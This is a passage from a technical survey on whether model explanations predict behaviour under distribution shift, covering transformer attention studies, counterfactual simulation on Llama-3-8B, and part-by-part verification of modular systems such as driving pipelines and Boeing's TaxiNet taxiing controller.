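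Dasgupta and colleagues also divided the test set into two populations. The first contained about three quarters of the low earners and a quarter of the high earners, and the second contained the rest. Of four explanation methods, Anchors was the most consistent on the first population, at 0.934, and SHAP (with its values rounded) was the most consistent on the second, at 0.885. Anchors therefore scored at least about five points lower on the second population, although only the mix of incomes had changed. This is a mild shift, since both populations come from the same census, and the experiment tests consistency, not whether a rule written for one population holds in the other.

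An engineer can measure faithfulness again at a new hospital without any diagnoses, because both measures compare the model only with itself. But she has to run the model on the new data first, and she needs enough images for the same explanations to recur. In one test on a decision tree with 2,048 possible explanations, all perfectly faithful, the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 records.

### Simplified models that stop matching the original

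Explanations of a network's internal workings usually simplify them, and the simplification can lose exactly what the network needs for new inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer reads a sequence of words or characters. Its attention heads decide how much each position draws on the others. In each head, position $i$ has a query vector $q_i$ and position $j$ has a key vector $k_j$, and the attention that $i$ pays to $j$ is

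$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m}}$$

Researchers often try to understand an attention head by keeping only the few directions in which its queries and keys vary most, then plotting the result. Friedman and colleagues put the reduced vectors back into the network and compared its predictions with those of the original.

The networks had learned to close brackets correctly in strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested at most ten deep. With only four directions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket arrangements that had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified version often differed from it, so anyone relying on the simplified version would have forecast failures that did not happen.

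Suppose, for example, that an alarm sounds if either of two internal numbers, $a$ and $b$, is 1. In the known data, $a$ is 1 in half of the images and $b$ in 1% of them, independently of each other. A number that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has variance $p(1-p)$, which gives 0.25 for $a$ and 0.0099 for $b$. Keeping only $a$ therefore preserves 96% of their total variance. An alarm that uses only $a$ agrees with the real one on 99.5% of the known images, because the two differ only when $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1. At a hospital where $b$ is 1 in half of the images and nothing else changes, they agree on 75%.

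In the bracket networks, the strongest directions encoded coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even. Friedman and colleagues found that a simplified version with eight directions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original network still succeeded. They suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data might help in some cases, though the result could still omit an important feature that varies little.

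Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, by generalising slightly better than the original network. It made each position attend only to the bracket with the highest attention. It was made without using any data, so a biased sample can't explain the error. The simplification matched the original on new arrangements, but it was slightly more accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time. A researcher who tested it only on new arrangements would have accepted it and then overestimated the network's accuracy on the deeper strings.

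Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in somewhat larger networks trained on Java to predict the next character of computer code. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the simplified networks matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest for names that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one head that seemed to copy such names reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because the surrounding code gives enough hints about which bracket comes next.

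### One set of strings, two rules

A direct forecast is harder than checking a simplification. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets, and asked whether their behaviour on new strings could be predicted from attention on known ones. The training strings fitted two rules. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The counting rule accepts the string if

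$$o(n)=c(n)$$

The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened:

$$o(j)\ge c(j)\quad\text{for every } j$$

| String | $o(j)-c(j)$ after each symbol | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | accept | accept | known |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | reject | reject | known |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | accept | reject | new |

Every known string was like one of the first two, so a network could get them all right using either rule. The new strings were all like the third, with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in an invalid order.

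The networks differed in the number of layers (one to three), the number of attention heads, the random seed, and the strength of weight decay (a penalty that keeps a network's internal numbers small). All reached at least 99% accuracy on known strings. On the 1,000 new strings, 66 networks accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90%, which is close to what the nesting rule requires. Many of the others fell in between.

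Another 18 networks followed a third rule, which nobody had planned, and accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket. This rule is right for only about 75% of known strings, so the networks cannot have been using it on those. Li and colleagues suspect it is a leftover from early in training, which the finished network suppresses on known strings but not on new ones. If so, a perfectly accurate explanation of the networks' answers to known strings would have given the wrong rule for new ones.

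### What the attention patterns predicted

To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention heads at the last position in the string, where the network gives its answer. In `())(`, the third symbol violates the nesting condition, because by then two brackets have closed and only one has opened. Some heads separated such violations from the other positions by giving one group more attention than the other. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the known strings that contained both kinds of position. This information has no obvious use in counting brackets, so they expected networks with such a head to follow the nesting rule.

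Predictions based on the explanations were mostly right. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings. However, only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head, so checking for one would miss many cases. One-layer networks never had a hierarchical head and never learned the nesting rule.

Li and colleagues then compared the forecast with one made without looking inside the networks. They used AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the cough experiment, to score how well each method ranked nesting networks above the others. A score of 0.5 again means guesswork. Both methods had access to other networks with the same training settings in the first test, but not in the second.

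| Basis of the forecast | Familiar settings | Unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For familiar settings, an engineer could predict a network's behaviour better from records of similar networks than from its attention patterns. For an unfamiliar combination of depth and weight decay, those records would be almost useless, but the attention patterns would still help. The second row gives less reason to think that explanations themselves help. It comes from a statistical model that used simple summaries, such as the largest attention weight, and included no measure of nesting. This model predicted behaviour at least as well as the head that a person could understand.

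### Heads that predict a rule without producing it

The hierarchical heads came in two main types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to the violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last symbol is a violation, and otherwise attends more to the other positions. In `()))`, both types attend more to the third and fourth symbols. In `())(`, the first type attends more to the third symbol and the second type attends more to the other three.

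Either type of head might help to apply the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this by ablation, forcing every head in a network to spread its attention evenly. Networks with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less well on new strings, as expected if those heads helped to apply it. But networks with sign-matching heads followed it better, so those heads seemed to interfere with the rule even though their presence was a sign of it.

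The second result holds only for heads that Li and colleagues classified by their behaviour on the new strings, a condition that the paper's summary leaves out. When they classified heads on known strings, ablation tended to make both types of network worse at nesting. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on known strings switched to favouring violations on new ones, which may explain the difference. Heads classified on new strings also predicted the nesting rule, so a head can predict a behaviour that it hinders. But an engineer with only known strings could not have identified these heads.

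The same ablation lowered accuracy on known strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on known and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Someone who disabled the attention patterns and tested the network only on known strings might conclude that the patterns didn't matter, and would often be wrong about new strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup mechanisms that work on known strings but fail on others.

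### Turning statements into questions

A second test used 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. They were larger, with six layers and about 19 million parameters each, and differed essentially only in their random seeds. A network should turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" Two rules give this result. The first moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the second moves the auxiliary of the main clause. But for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

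Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of their attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of known sentences. They found one in 59 of the 79 networks. These networks were more likely to use the main-clause rule on new sentences, but the prediction was weaker than for brackets. The published precision (0.76) and recall (0.85) imply that 45 of the 59 networks with the head mostly followed this rule, compared with 8 of the 20 without it. Since 53 of the 79 networks did so overall, finding the head raises the probability only from 67% to 76%. Not finding it changes the probability more, lowering it to 40%.

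The weaker result is unsurprising because in every known sentence the auxiliary of the main clause was also the first auxiliary, so a head that looks for the first one would have passed the same test. Lee and colleagues' imagined text, in which all doctors are men, has the same ambiguity. Disabling the heads changed the networks' choices on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average and left accuracy on known sentences perfect. The heads were a sign of the main-clause rule, but the experiment gives no evidence that they carried it out.

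### Swapping one part of a calculation

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which answers from one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would be wrong. They started with tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out at least part of the model's method, then checked whether the model still used that method on altered prompts.

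In the simplest task, the model has to judge whether a price lies within a range. One prompt might ask whether an item that costs $5 costs between $2 and $8. The known method has two checks, whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, and the answer is "yes" only if both are true. The researchers need to find where the model stores the result of each check. An interchange intervention does this by moving one result from one prompt to another:

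1. Run the model on a base prompt, "Is $3 between $4 and $9?" The lower check is false and the upper check is true, so the answer is "no".
2. Run it on a source prompt, "Is $5 between $2 and $8?" Both checks are true, so the answer is "yes".
3. Run the base prompt again, but replace the internal activity thought to hold the lower check with the activity from the source prompt.
4. See whether the answer changes. If this activity really holds the result of the lower check, both checks are now true and the model should answer "yes", even though $3 is not between $4 and $9.

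The result of a check doesn't sit in one unit, so the researchers have to replace a direction, or a few directions, in the activity of a layer. If $r_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{source}}$ are the activities for the two prompts, and the rows of the matrix $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new activity is

$$r_{\text{new}}=(I-U^{\top}U)\,r_{\text{base}}+U^{\top}U\,r_{\text{source}}$$

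The first term keeps everything in the base activity outside the chosen directions, and the second adds the source activity along them. Training adjusts $U$ until the swaps produce the answers the known method predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that do so. Huang and colleagues located the lower check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper check in layers 11 and 12, both at the whole-number part of the item's price.

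Counterfactual simulation uses the same swap to judge an answer to a new kind of prompt. Suppose the prices are now in pounds, and the model answers "yes" when someone asks whether £5 is between £2 and £8. If it used the known method, both checks should have come out true. To test the lower check, take a dollar prompt that the model answered correctly with "no" because only the lower check failed. Insert the lower check from the pound prompt. The answer should change to "yes". Repeat this with other dollar prompts, and test the upper check in the same way. With $k$ swaps, the score is

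$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf 1\big[\text{answer after swap } i=\text{answer that the known method predicts}\big]$$

A low score suggests that the model did not compute the checks properly for the pound prompt, so its answer is more likely to be wrong. Using many dollar prompts averages out the effect of everything else in them.

### How well the swaps predicted mistakes

The other four tasks were less tidy:

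- **Names:** find the name that occurs only once in a short story.
- **Cities:** name the country that a city belongs to.
- **Exam questions:** choose the right option in a multiple-choice test.
- **Harry Potter:** obey an instruction to pretend not to know the books.

For each task, Huang and colleagues made two changes that left the correct method the same but lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. They compared the swaps with two older ways of predicting mistakes. One uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the words of its own answer. The other uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict whether the answer will be right from the model's internal activity at the end of a prompt. The table gives the same measure as before, here called AUC-ROC, for ranking correct answers above wrong ones. For confidence, it gives the best of four versions.

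| Task | Prompts | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Known | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Prices | Other currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names | Known | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Names | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Cities | Known | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.908 |
| Cities | Other language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities | Different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
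| Exam questions | Known | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Exam questions | Misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter | Known | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| Harry Potter | Longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter | Reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The price task shows how a method's record on known data can mislead. On the dollar prompts, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907, so an engineer choosing between them would have picked the probe. When only the currency sign changed, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation to 0.856. The probe was meant to detect failures, but it had presumably learned a shortcut itself, some feature that indicated wrong answers only in the dollar prompts.

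Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes (seven are in the table) and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. On the seven changes in the table, it beat the better of the other two columns by an average of 8 points, but the average was 23 points for prices and names and only 2 points for the other five. Researchers knew the model's full method for the price and name tasks. For exam questions, they knew only how the model handles a multiple-choice format, and for longer Harry Potter passages, the model's confidence predicted its behaviour better than counterfactual simulation did.

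The advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence also depended on the size of the shift. In the cities task, Huang and colleagues took the prompt's two worked examples from a single country. With cities in Vietnam, the model's accuracy barely changed, and counterfactual simulation and the best version of confidence both scored about 0.93. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, and the score for confidence dropped to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. The extra work of counterfactual simulation may therefore not be worthwhile for mild shifts.

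### Must a predictive explanation be causal?

The two groups draw nearly opposite conclusions. Huang and colleagues found many internal features that predicted the model's mistakes on known prompts, but only the few that affected its answers still predicted mistakes when the prompts were changed. They conclude that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour.

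Li and colleagues reply that other sciences learn a lot from correlations. Geneticists can link red hair to a person's response to painkillers without editing any genes. Editing a gene can also disturb unrelated processes. On this view, an attention pattern is a good explanation if it predicts what the network will do, even if it isn't part of the mechanism. An earlier version of the bracket study, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), already disputed the idea that only interventions can explain a model's behaviour.

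Part of the disagreement arises because the two groups were predicting different things. Li and colleagues compared many networks to predict which rule each had learned. Training might produce both the nesting rule and a particular attention pattern, so the pattern can identify the rule without helping to apply it. Huang and colleagues compared many inputs to one model to predict whether each answer would be right. That depends on the calculation that produced the answer, so there is less reason to expect a feature with no part in the calculation to stay informative when the prompt changes.

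Relying on a sign that isn't a cause carries the same risk as the X-ray classifier's reliance on the tag. The sign is correlated with the behaviour in the networks collected so far, but it may not be in networks trained differently. The fall from 0.85 to 0.73 on unfamiliar training settings is what one would expect if the correlation holds only partly.

Causal evidence doesn't remove the risk, though, if it comes only from known data. The correlation of 0.24 in the bracket networks means that an ablation's effect on familiar strings was a poor guide to its effect on new ones. Huang and colleagues themselves found features in early layers that strongly affected the answers but hardly predicted mistakes, probably because the model computes these features correctly even when its answer is wrong. Lee and colleagues add that the same intervention often has different effects on similar inputs,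 and that several features can appear to control the same behaviour. So a causal test is a good way to discard features that merely correlate with the behaviour, but its result on known data may not generalise to unseen data.

### The cost of a forecast

The bracket study needed many comparable networks. Training them took little compute because the largest transformer had about 153,000 adjustable numbers, but few organisations could train even a dozen copies of a large language model. Researchers also had to run the networks on new strings to learn whether the attention patterns predicted the networks' behaviour, and an engineer who has those strings can test her own network on them directly. The approach would save work if a pattern found in small networks also identified the rule in a large one. Li and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because single heads matter less in large models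 and researchers seldom know the possible rules in advance.

Counterfactual simulation needs only one model, but it requires a known method for the task and examples for locating the method's steps in the model. For questions about prices, anyone who knows the method can work out the correct answer without looking inside the model. The technique is more useful for questions about cities, where researchers know the route from city to country to answer but don't need to know which country each city is in. It checks answers one at a time, after the new prompt has arrived. That would help a company flag doubtful answers in use, but it doesn't identify beforehand which kinds of prompt will cause trouble.

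*Inside-Out* (2026) extends this line of work to image models. It identifies circuits, the connected internal parts that produce a model's output, and derives two measures from them, one for choosing between models before deployment and one for monitoring a model afterwards. Both measures require the new images but not their correct labels.

Researchers can also predict a specific failure of a single model. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gurnee and others of how a language model counts. Gurnee and his colleagues used the model's attention patterns to work out an input that should mislead it, a kind of visual illusion, and used that input to confirm their account of the mechanism. A hospital could use such predictions to learn in advance which inputs to avoid. But researchers can't estimate from one confirmed failure how many others they did not think of.

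## How is a system built from several components checked part by part?

A forecast about one large network has to cover everything that network does. If engineers design a system as several parts, they can make and check smaller claims about each part. A driving system, for example, might have three parts. Perception turns camera images into a list of objects and their distances, prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, and planning chooses the steering and braking. A single network could go straight from images to steering, but it would produce no list of objects for anyone to inspect.

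Suppose the car brakes too late for a cyclist in fog. The engineers look up what each part produced at the time. Perception reported the cyclist at 60 metres when the true distance was 40, and the other two parts responded correctly to a cyclist at 60 metres, so the fault is in perception. One benefit of dividing a task, according to Sun and Guyon (2023) in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, is that engineers can trace a failure to one stage and leave the others unchanged.

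Each part also has its own conditions of use. Perception depends on the weather and the camera. The planner receives objects and distances rather than images, so fog affects it only by changing those inputs.

### When good parts make a good whole

Suppose each of the three parts fails in at most 2% of cases, and the car is safe whenever all three do their jobs. The car then fails in at most 6% of cases. To see why, sort the car's failures by the first part that went wrong. If $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$ stand for failures of perception, prediction and planning, then

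$$P(\text{car fails})\le P(F_1)+P(F_2\text{ but not }F_1)+P(F_3\text{ but neither }F_1\text{ nor }F_2)\le 0.02+0.02+0.02$$

The limit holds regardless of how the failures are related. If all three parts fail on the same cases, the total failure rate is 2%. If they fail independently, it is $1-0.98^3$, or about 5.9%.

The engineers have only estimates of these rates, and the uncertainties add up too. If each part failed 200 times in 10,000 tests, its true failure rate could be about 2.3%, which raises the limit for the car to about 7%. Each estimate might have a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so the engineers can be only 85% sure that all three are right.

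The calculation also requires them to measure each rate on the inputs that the part receives inside the car. Testing prediction on hand-marked positions is easier, but it doesn't show how well prediction works on perception's estimates.

New conditions can break this requirement even if every part keeps passing its own test. Suppose perception counts as correct when its distance estimate is within 1 metre of the true distance. Its estimates for a standing pedestrian are steady in clear weather, but in fog they jump by half a metre between images taken a tenth of a second apart. Perception still fails in only 2% of cases. But prediction calculates speed from the change in position, and half a metre in a tenth of a second is 5 metres per second, a running pace, so it predicts that the standing pedestrian will run. The engineers measured prediction's 2% failure rate on steady estimates, so neither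 that figure nor the 6% limit applies in fog.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fixes That Fail* that replacing one model in a software update can change the inputs to every model after it, even when the test set stays the same.

### Errors that cancel

A system can also work because two of its parts are wrong in opposite directions. Suppose the detector reports every distance 2 metres short, and the planner has learned to add 2 metres. When a car is 30 metres ahead, the detector reports 28, the planner corrects this to 30, and the system brakes correctly. If engineers then install a detector that correctly reports 30, the planner will still add 2 metres and brake as if the car were 32 metres away. If it normally stops 1 metre behind an obstacle, it will now brake to stop 1 metre beyond the other car's bumper.

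The new detector would test as an improvement, though tests of the old system would have found no fault. Like a shortcut, the cancellation may fail on unseen data. A different camera or a dark road could change the detector's error while the planner still added 2 metres.

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, found interactions of this kind in a system that writes captions for photographs. Its first part lists words for the objects and activities it detects. A language model, which never receives the photograph, turns the words into 500 possible captions, and a third part picks the best one. To find out which part to improve, Nushi and colleagues paid people to correct one part's output for 1,000 photographs, fed the corrections back into the system, and asked other people to judge the new captions.

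| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Objects in the word list | 69.1% |
| Activities in the word list | 57.1% |
| Objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Implausible or clumsy captions | 59.3% |
| Choice of the final caption | 73.6% |
| Everything | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse, by seven photographs in 1,000. That could be chance, but individual cases show how a correction can make a caption worse. For one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the word list wrongly included "computer". After people removed the word, the caption described a person instead of a teddy bear, because the language model gave a teddy bear in glasses a low probability.

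The system's designers had expected improvements to the first part to help most, but correcting the final choice helped more. Inspecting the outputs traced the error with the cyclist in fog to one part, but some captioning errors involved several. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the image. The first part had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had built an odd sentence around it, and the third part had chosen that sentence.

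Wu and colleagues found that performance fell in a system much closer to the driving example. One network estimates depth from a pair of camera images, and other networks use its estimates to find cars and pedestrians. Training the depth network with a different measure of error reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the car detector on the improved output, but its average precision, a score out of 100, fell from 39.91 to 38.75.

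Here the new depth network was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate further away, where most of the cars were. Its average score had improved because of gains at distances that mattered less to the car detector, and the errors had not been cancelling each other out.

Wu and colleagues separate three ways in which a second part $w$ can fall short when it works from the output of a first part $v$. Write $L$ for the error of the whole system and $L^*$ for the lowest error that any system could reach. Let $w_1$ be the best conceivable second part for this $v$, and $w_2$ the best one that the chosen design allows. Then

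$$L(w,v)-L^*=\big[L(w_1,v)-L^*\big]+\big[L(w_2,v)-L(w_1,v)\big]+\big[L(w,v)-L(w_2,v)\big]$$

The first bracket is the damage done by $v$, which no second part could repair. The second comes from the limits of the design of $w$, and the third from its training. For cars, the first bracket probably grew. For pedestrians, the test covered only people within 20 metres, where the new depth estimates were better, but the score of one of the two detectors Wu and colleagues tried still fell from 34.42 to 27.64. That detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When they were removed from its training data, the better depth network raised the score from 30.53 to 34.20. The fault was therefore in the second part, although a change to the first part had exposed it.

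### Writing down what each part needs

Engineers can guard against such surprises by stating what each part requires from the others. In assume-guarantee reasoning, every part has a contract, which consists of an assumption $A$ about what the part receives and a guarantee $G$ about what it then does. For the driving system, two of the contracts might be:

- **Perception:** if visibility is at least 100 metres, every distance is within 1 metre of the truth.
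- **Planning:** if every distance is within 1 metre of the truth, the car stops before it reaches an obstacle.

Perception's guarantee is the planner's assumption, so the two contracts together imply that the car will stop whenever visibility is at least 100 metres. They don't cover visibility of 50 metres, and the engineers know this without testing in fog. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines controlled by learned software, recommends this approach because engineers generally can't build and verify a faithful model of the whole system.

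Contracts can also come with probabilities. *ScenicProver* (2025), a tool for testing systems in simulation, counts a run as satisfying a contract if $A$ implies $G$, so the probability of satisfying it is

$$P(A\Rightarrow G)=1-P(A\text{ holds but }G\text{ fails})$$

A run in which the assumption is false therefore counts as a success. If visibility reaches 100 metres in only 10% of runs, and the perception component fails to meet its guarantee in half of those, the contract still holds in 95% of runs. Readers need to know how often the assumption held to interpret such a score.

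The assumption in a contract is hard to write for a learned component. A perception component might need dry roads as well as good visibility, and nobody would know this if all the test drives took place in summer. Post-hoc explanations could help to find such conditions. For example, if they show that a network finds cars by their shadows, its contract must include sunshine as an assumption.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

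*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet receives a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. A controller then steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

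Let $M_1$ be the controller together with the aircraft's movements, $M_2$ the camera together with the network, and $P$ the two safety limits. The reasoning follows the rule

$$\frac{\langle A,M_1,P\rangle\qquad\langle\text{true},M_2,A\rangle}{\langle\text{true},M_1\parallel M_2,P\rangle}$$

The top-left statement is that $M_1$ stays within the limits as long as its surroundings satisfy $A$. The top-right statement is that the camera and network satisfy $A$ without any conditions. If both are true, the combined system $M_1\parallel M_2$ stays within the limits.

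Păsăreanu and colleagues did not have to guess $A$, because a program can calculate it from $M_1$ alone:

1. Divide the distance from the line into three ranges (left, centre and right) and the heading into three as well. This gives nine possible estimates.
2. List every state that the controller and aircraft can reach if the network's estimates may be arbitrarily wrong. There are 99.
3. Mark the states that break a safety limit, then work backwards and mark those from which no estimate could prevent a violation.
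4. Forbid every sequence of estimates that could lead to a marked state. The sequences that remain make up the assumption.

The result has only 7 states, so a person can read it. Suppose the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight, but the network's mistake causes a right turn. The aircraft is now on the right and heading further right, and only a left turn will keep it on the taxiway. Three of the nine estimates produce a left turn, so the assumption allows those three and forbids the other six. Two of the three are wrong but harmless, so the network only has to avoid mistakes that would make the controller turn the wrong way or fail to turn.

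The method also works with a finer grid. With 101 distance ranges instead of three, the model of the controller and aircraft grew to 92,709 states, but the assumption had only 301 states and took about 82 seconds to compute.

Nobody can prove the top right of the rule, that the network always satisfies the assumption, because nobody can describe every image the camera might take. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore use the assumption as a monitor, which checks the network's estimates during operation and aborts when they form a forbidden sequence. A separate program confirmed that their model of the system stays within both limits when it includes the monitor.

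This guarantee holds under distribution shift because the proof allows for any error by the network. But it doesn't ensure that the aircraft makes progress. Păsăreanu and colleagues used error rates from 11,108 images to calculate that the chance of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. On an unfamiliar taxiway, the aircraft might stop constantly. The guarantee also relies on a simplified model of how the aircraft moves and assumes that stopping is safe.

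The limits are fairly loose. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was for the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. Staying within 8 metres is only enough to keep it on the taxiway.

### Replacing the network with its error rates

An airport can't learn from a worst-case analysis how often something will go wrong. To calculate this, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and network with a table of how often each true position leads to each estimate. The table for the heading reveals a fault that an average would not show.

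| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The network gets the heading right in 70% of images, but it recognises a left heading far more reliably than a right one. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the camera's position causes this difference. A program combines these rates with the controller and the aircraft's movements to calculate the chance that the aircraft will leave the taxiway within a given number of steps.

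They state that the calculation assumes no distribution shift. It also draws a new error at every step, as if successive images were unrelated, but a shadow that causes an error in one image is probably still there in the next. If a network makes a certain mistake in 2% of images, the chance of making it twice in a row is 0.04% when the errors are independent, but close to 2% when they persist. The calculated risk could therefore be too low even at the airport that supplied the images.

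The team added a guard that uses activity in the network's last layers to reject images the network is likely to get wrong. It accepted 82.1% of the images, and accuracy on the heading rose from 70% to 76%. The guard relies on patterns in a network's internal activity, like the probe that did badly when the currency changed, so it would need its own test on new taxiways.

*SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for estimating such risks from samples, tested what happens when the images change. In this version, the controller sets the steering angle from the estimated position $p$ and heading $\theta$ by a simple formula:

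$$\phi=-0.74\,p-0.44\,\theta$$

Any error in either estimate directly affects the steering. The simulated aircraft started 5 metres from the line and taxied for 100 metres, with random noise added to every pixel. It could not get within 1 metre of the line with the required 90% probability. Testing the controller alone would have found no fault in it.

### Parts that don't do what their names say

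All these checks rely on the outputs between the parts meaning what people think they mean. When engineers train the parts together and reward only the final answer, this can fail. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, examined neural module networks, which answer a question by running a short program made of small networks with names. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, the program is

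`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The module `find` should mark every dog, `filter` should keep the black ones, and the two counts should match if the sentence is true. In one example, the network correctly answered "false", but `find` had missed one of the dogs. `find` had merged its own task with that of `filter`. Someone who read the program as an explanation would have misunderstood how the network reached its answer.

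To measure this, experts drew the correct output of each module for 536 examples. Subramanian and colleagues then scored how well the modules' outputs matched the experts' answers. The highest score possible with the image regions available to the network was 0.89.

| Version | Correct answers | Match with the module names |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counter that only adds | 68.4% | 0.28 |
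| Counter that allows for overlapping regions | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| As above, with narrower inputs and separate training | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The system with the flexible counter gave the most correct answers, but its modules barely did the tasks they were named for. The counter had access to the picture, so it could do the finding and filtering itself. The simpler counters received only a probability for each region, so `find` had to do more of its own work. In the last version, each module received only the words meant for it, because the network's representation of "car" in "red car" would otherwise include some information about "red". Subramanian and colleagues also trained `find` and `filter` on separate examples with known answers.

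More faithful modules generalised better on text but not on pictures. In three picture tests with programs that were longer or differently combined than any in training, the least faithful version tended to do best. On text, a network that had learned questions about maximum values and "greater than" was tested on questions about minimum values and "less than". Its score rose from 32.3 to 78.3 when it was also trained on the correct output of individual modules. That training made the modules more faithful but also gave the network extra information, so the gain may not come from faithfulness itself.

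If engineers train all three parts of a driving system together, the system could develop the same fault. The number labelled "distance" might also encode information about how hard to brake, and the contract between perception and planning would then describe something that the planner doesn't use. The 2026 research agenda proposes formal specifications that relate a network's outputs to the symbols used by later parts. For networks already in use, the check by Subramanian and colleagues is more practical. Engineers work out what each part should produce in a few hundred cases and compare that with what it does produce.

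### New designs from familiar parts

Dividing a system into components can help most when the new cases are new arrangements of old parts. Engineers who design buildings train neural networks as fast substitutes for slow simulations of heat and airflow. According to *Component-Based Machine Learning for Indoor Flow and Temperature Fields Prediction* (2025), a single network for a whole room works only for the type and number of components in its training data, so it can't give a designer feedback on a room with an extra component. The paper proposes joining separately defined components into a model of the whole, as other engineers had already done to predict how much energy buildings need.

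Ten kinds of wall, ten kinds of window and ten kinds of roof make 1,000 possible buildings but only 30 parts to model. A building that nobody has simulated can consist entirely of parts that the networks were trained on. However, the heat that passes through a window depends on the temperature of the room, which depends on the walls and roof. An unusual combination could make the room hotter than any in the window network's training data, so the network would face a distribution shift even though it was trained on that kind of window. Engineers can catch the simplest cases by recording the range of inputs used to train each component's network and flagging any design that produces inputs outside it.

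### What safety guidance asks for

Guidance for aircraft and cars also works from the whole system down to its parts. In the second edition of its machine-learning guidance, published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to divide the system's functions among components, define the conditions in which each learned component will operate, and give numerical limits on how far its performance may fall on new data from those conditions. The agency also asks for explanations that suit engineers during development and users during operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues, who cite the 2021 edition, suggest that their error-rate analysis could supply some of the numbers needed for certification. Those numbers would still depend on the images staying the same.

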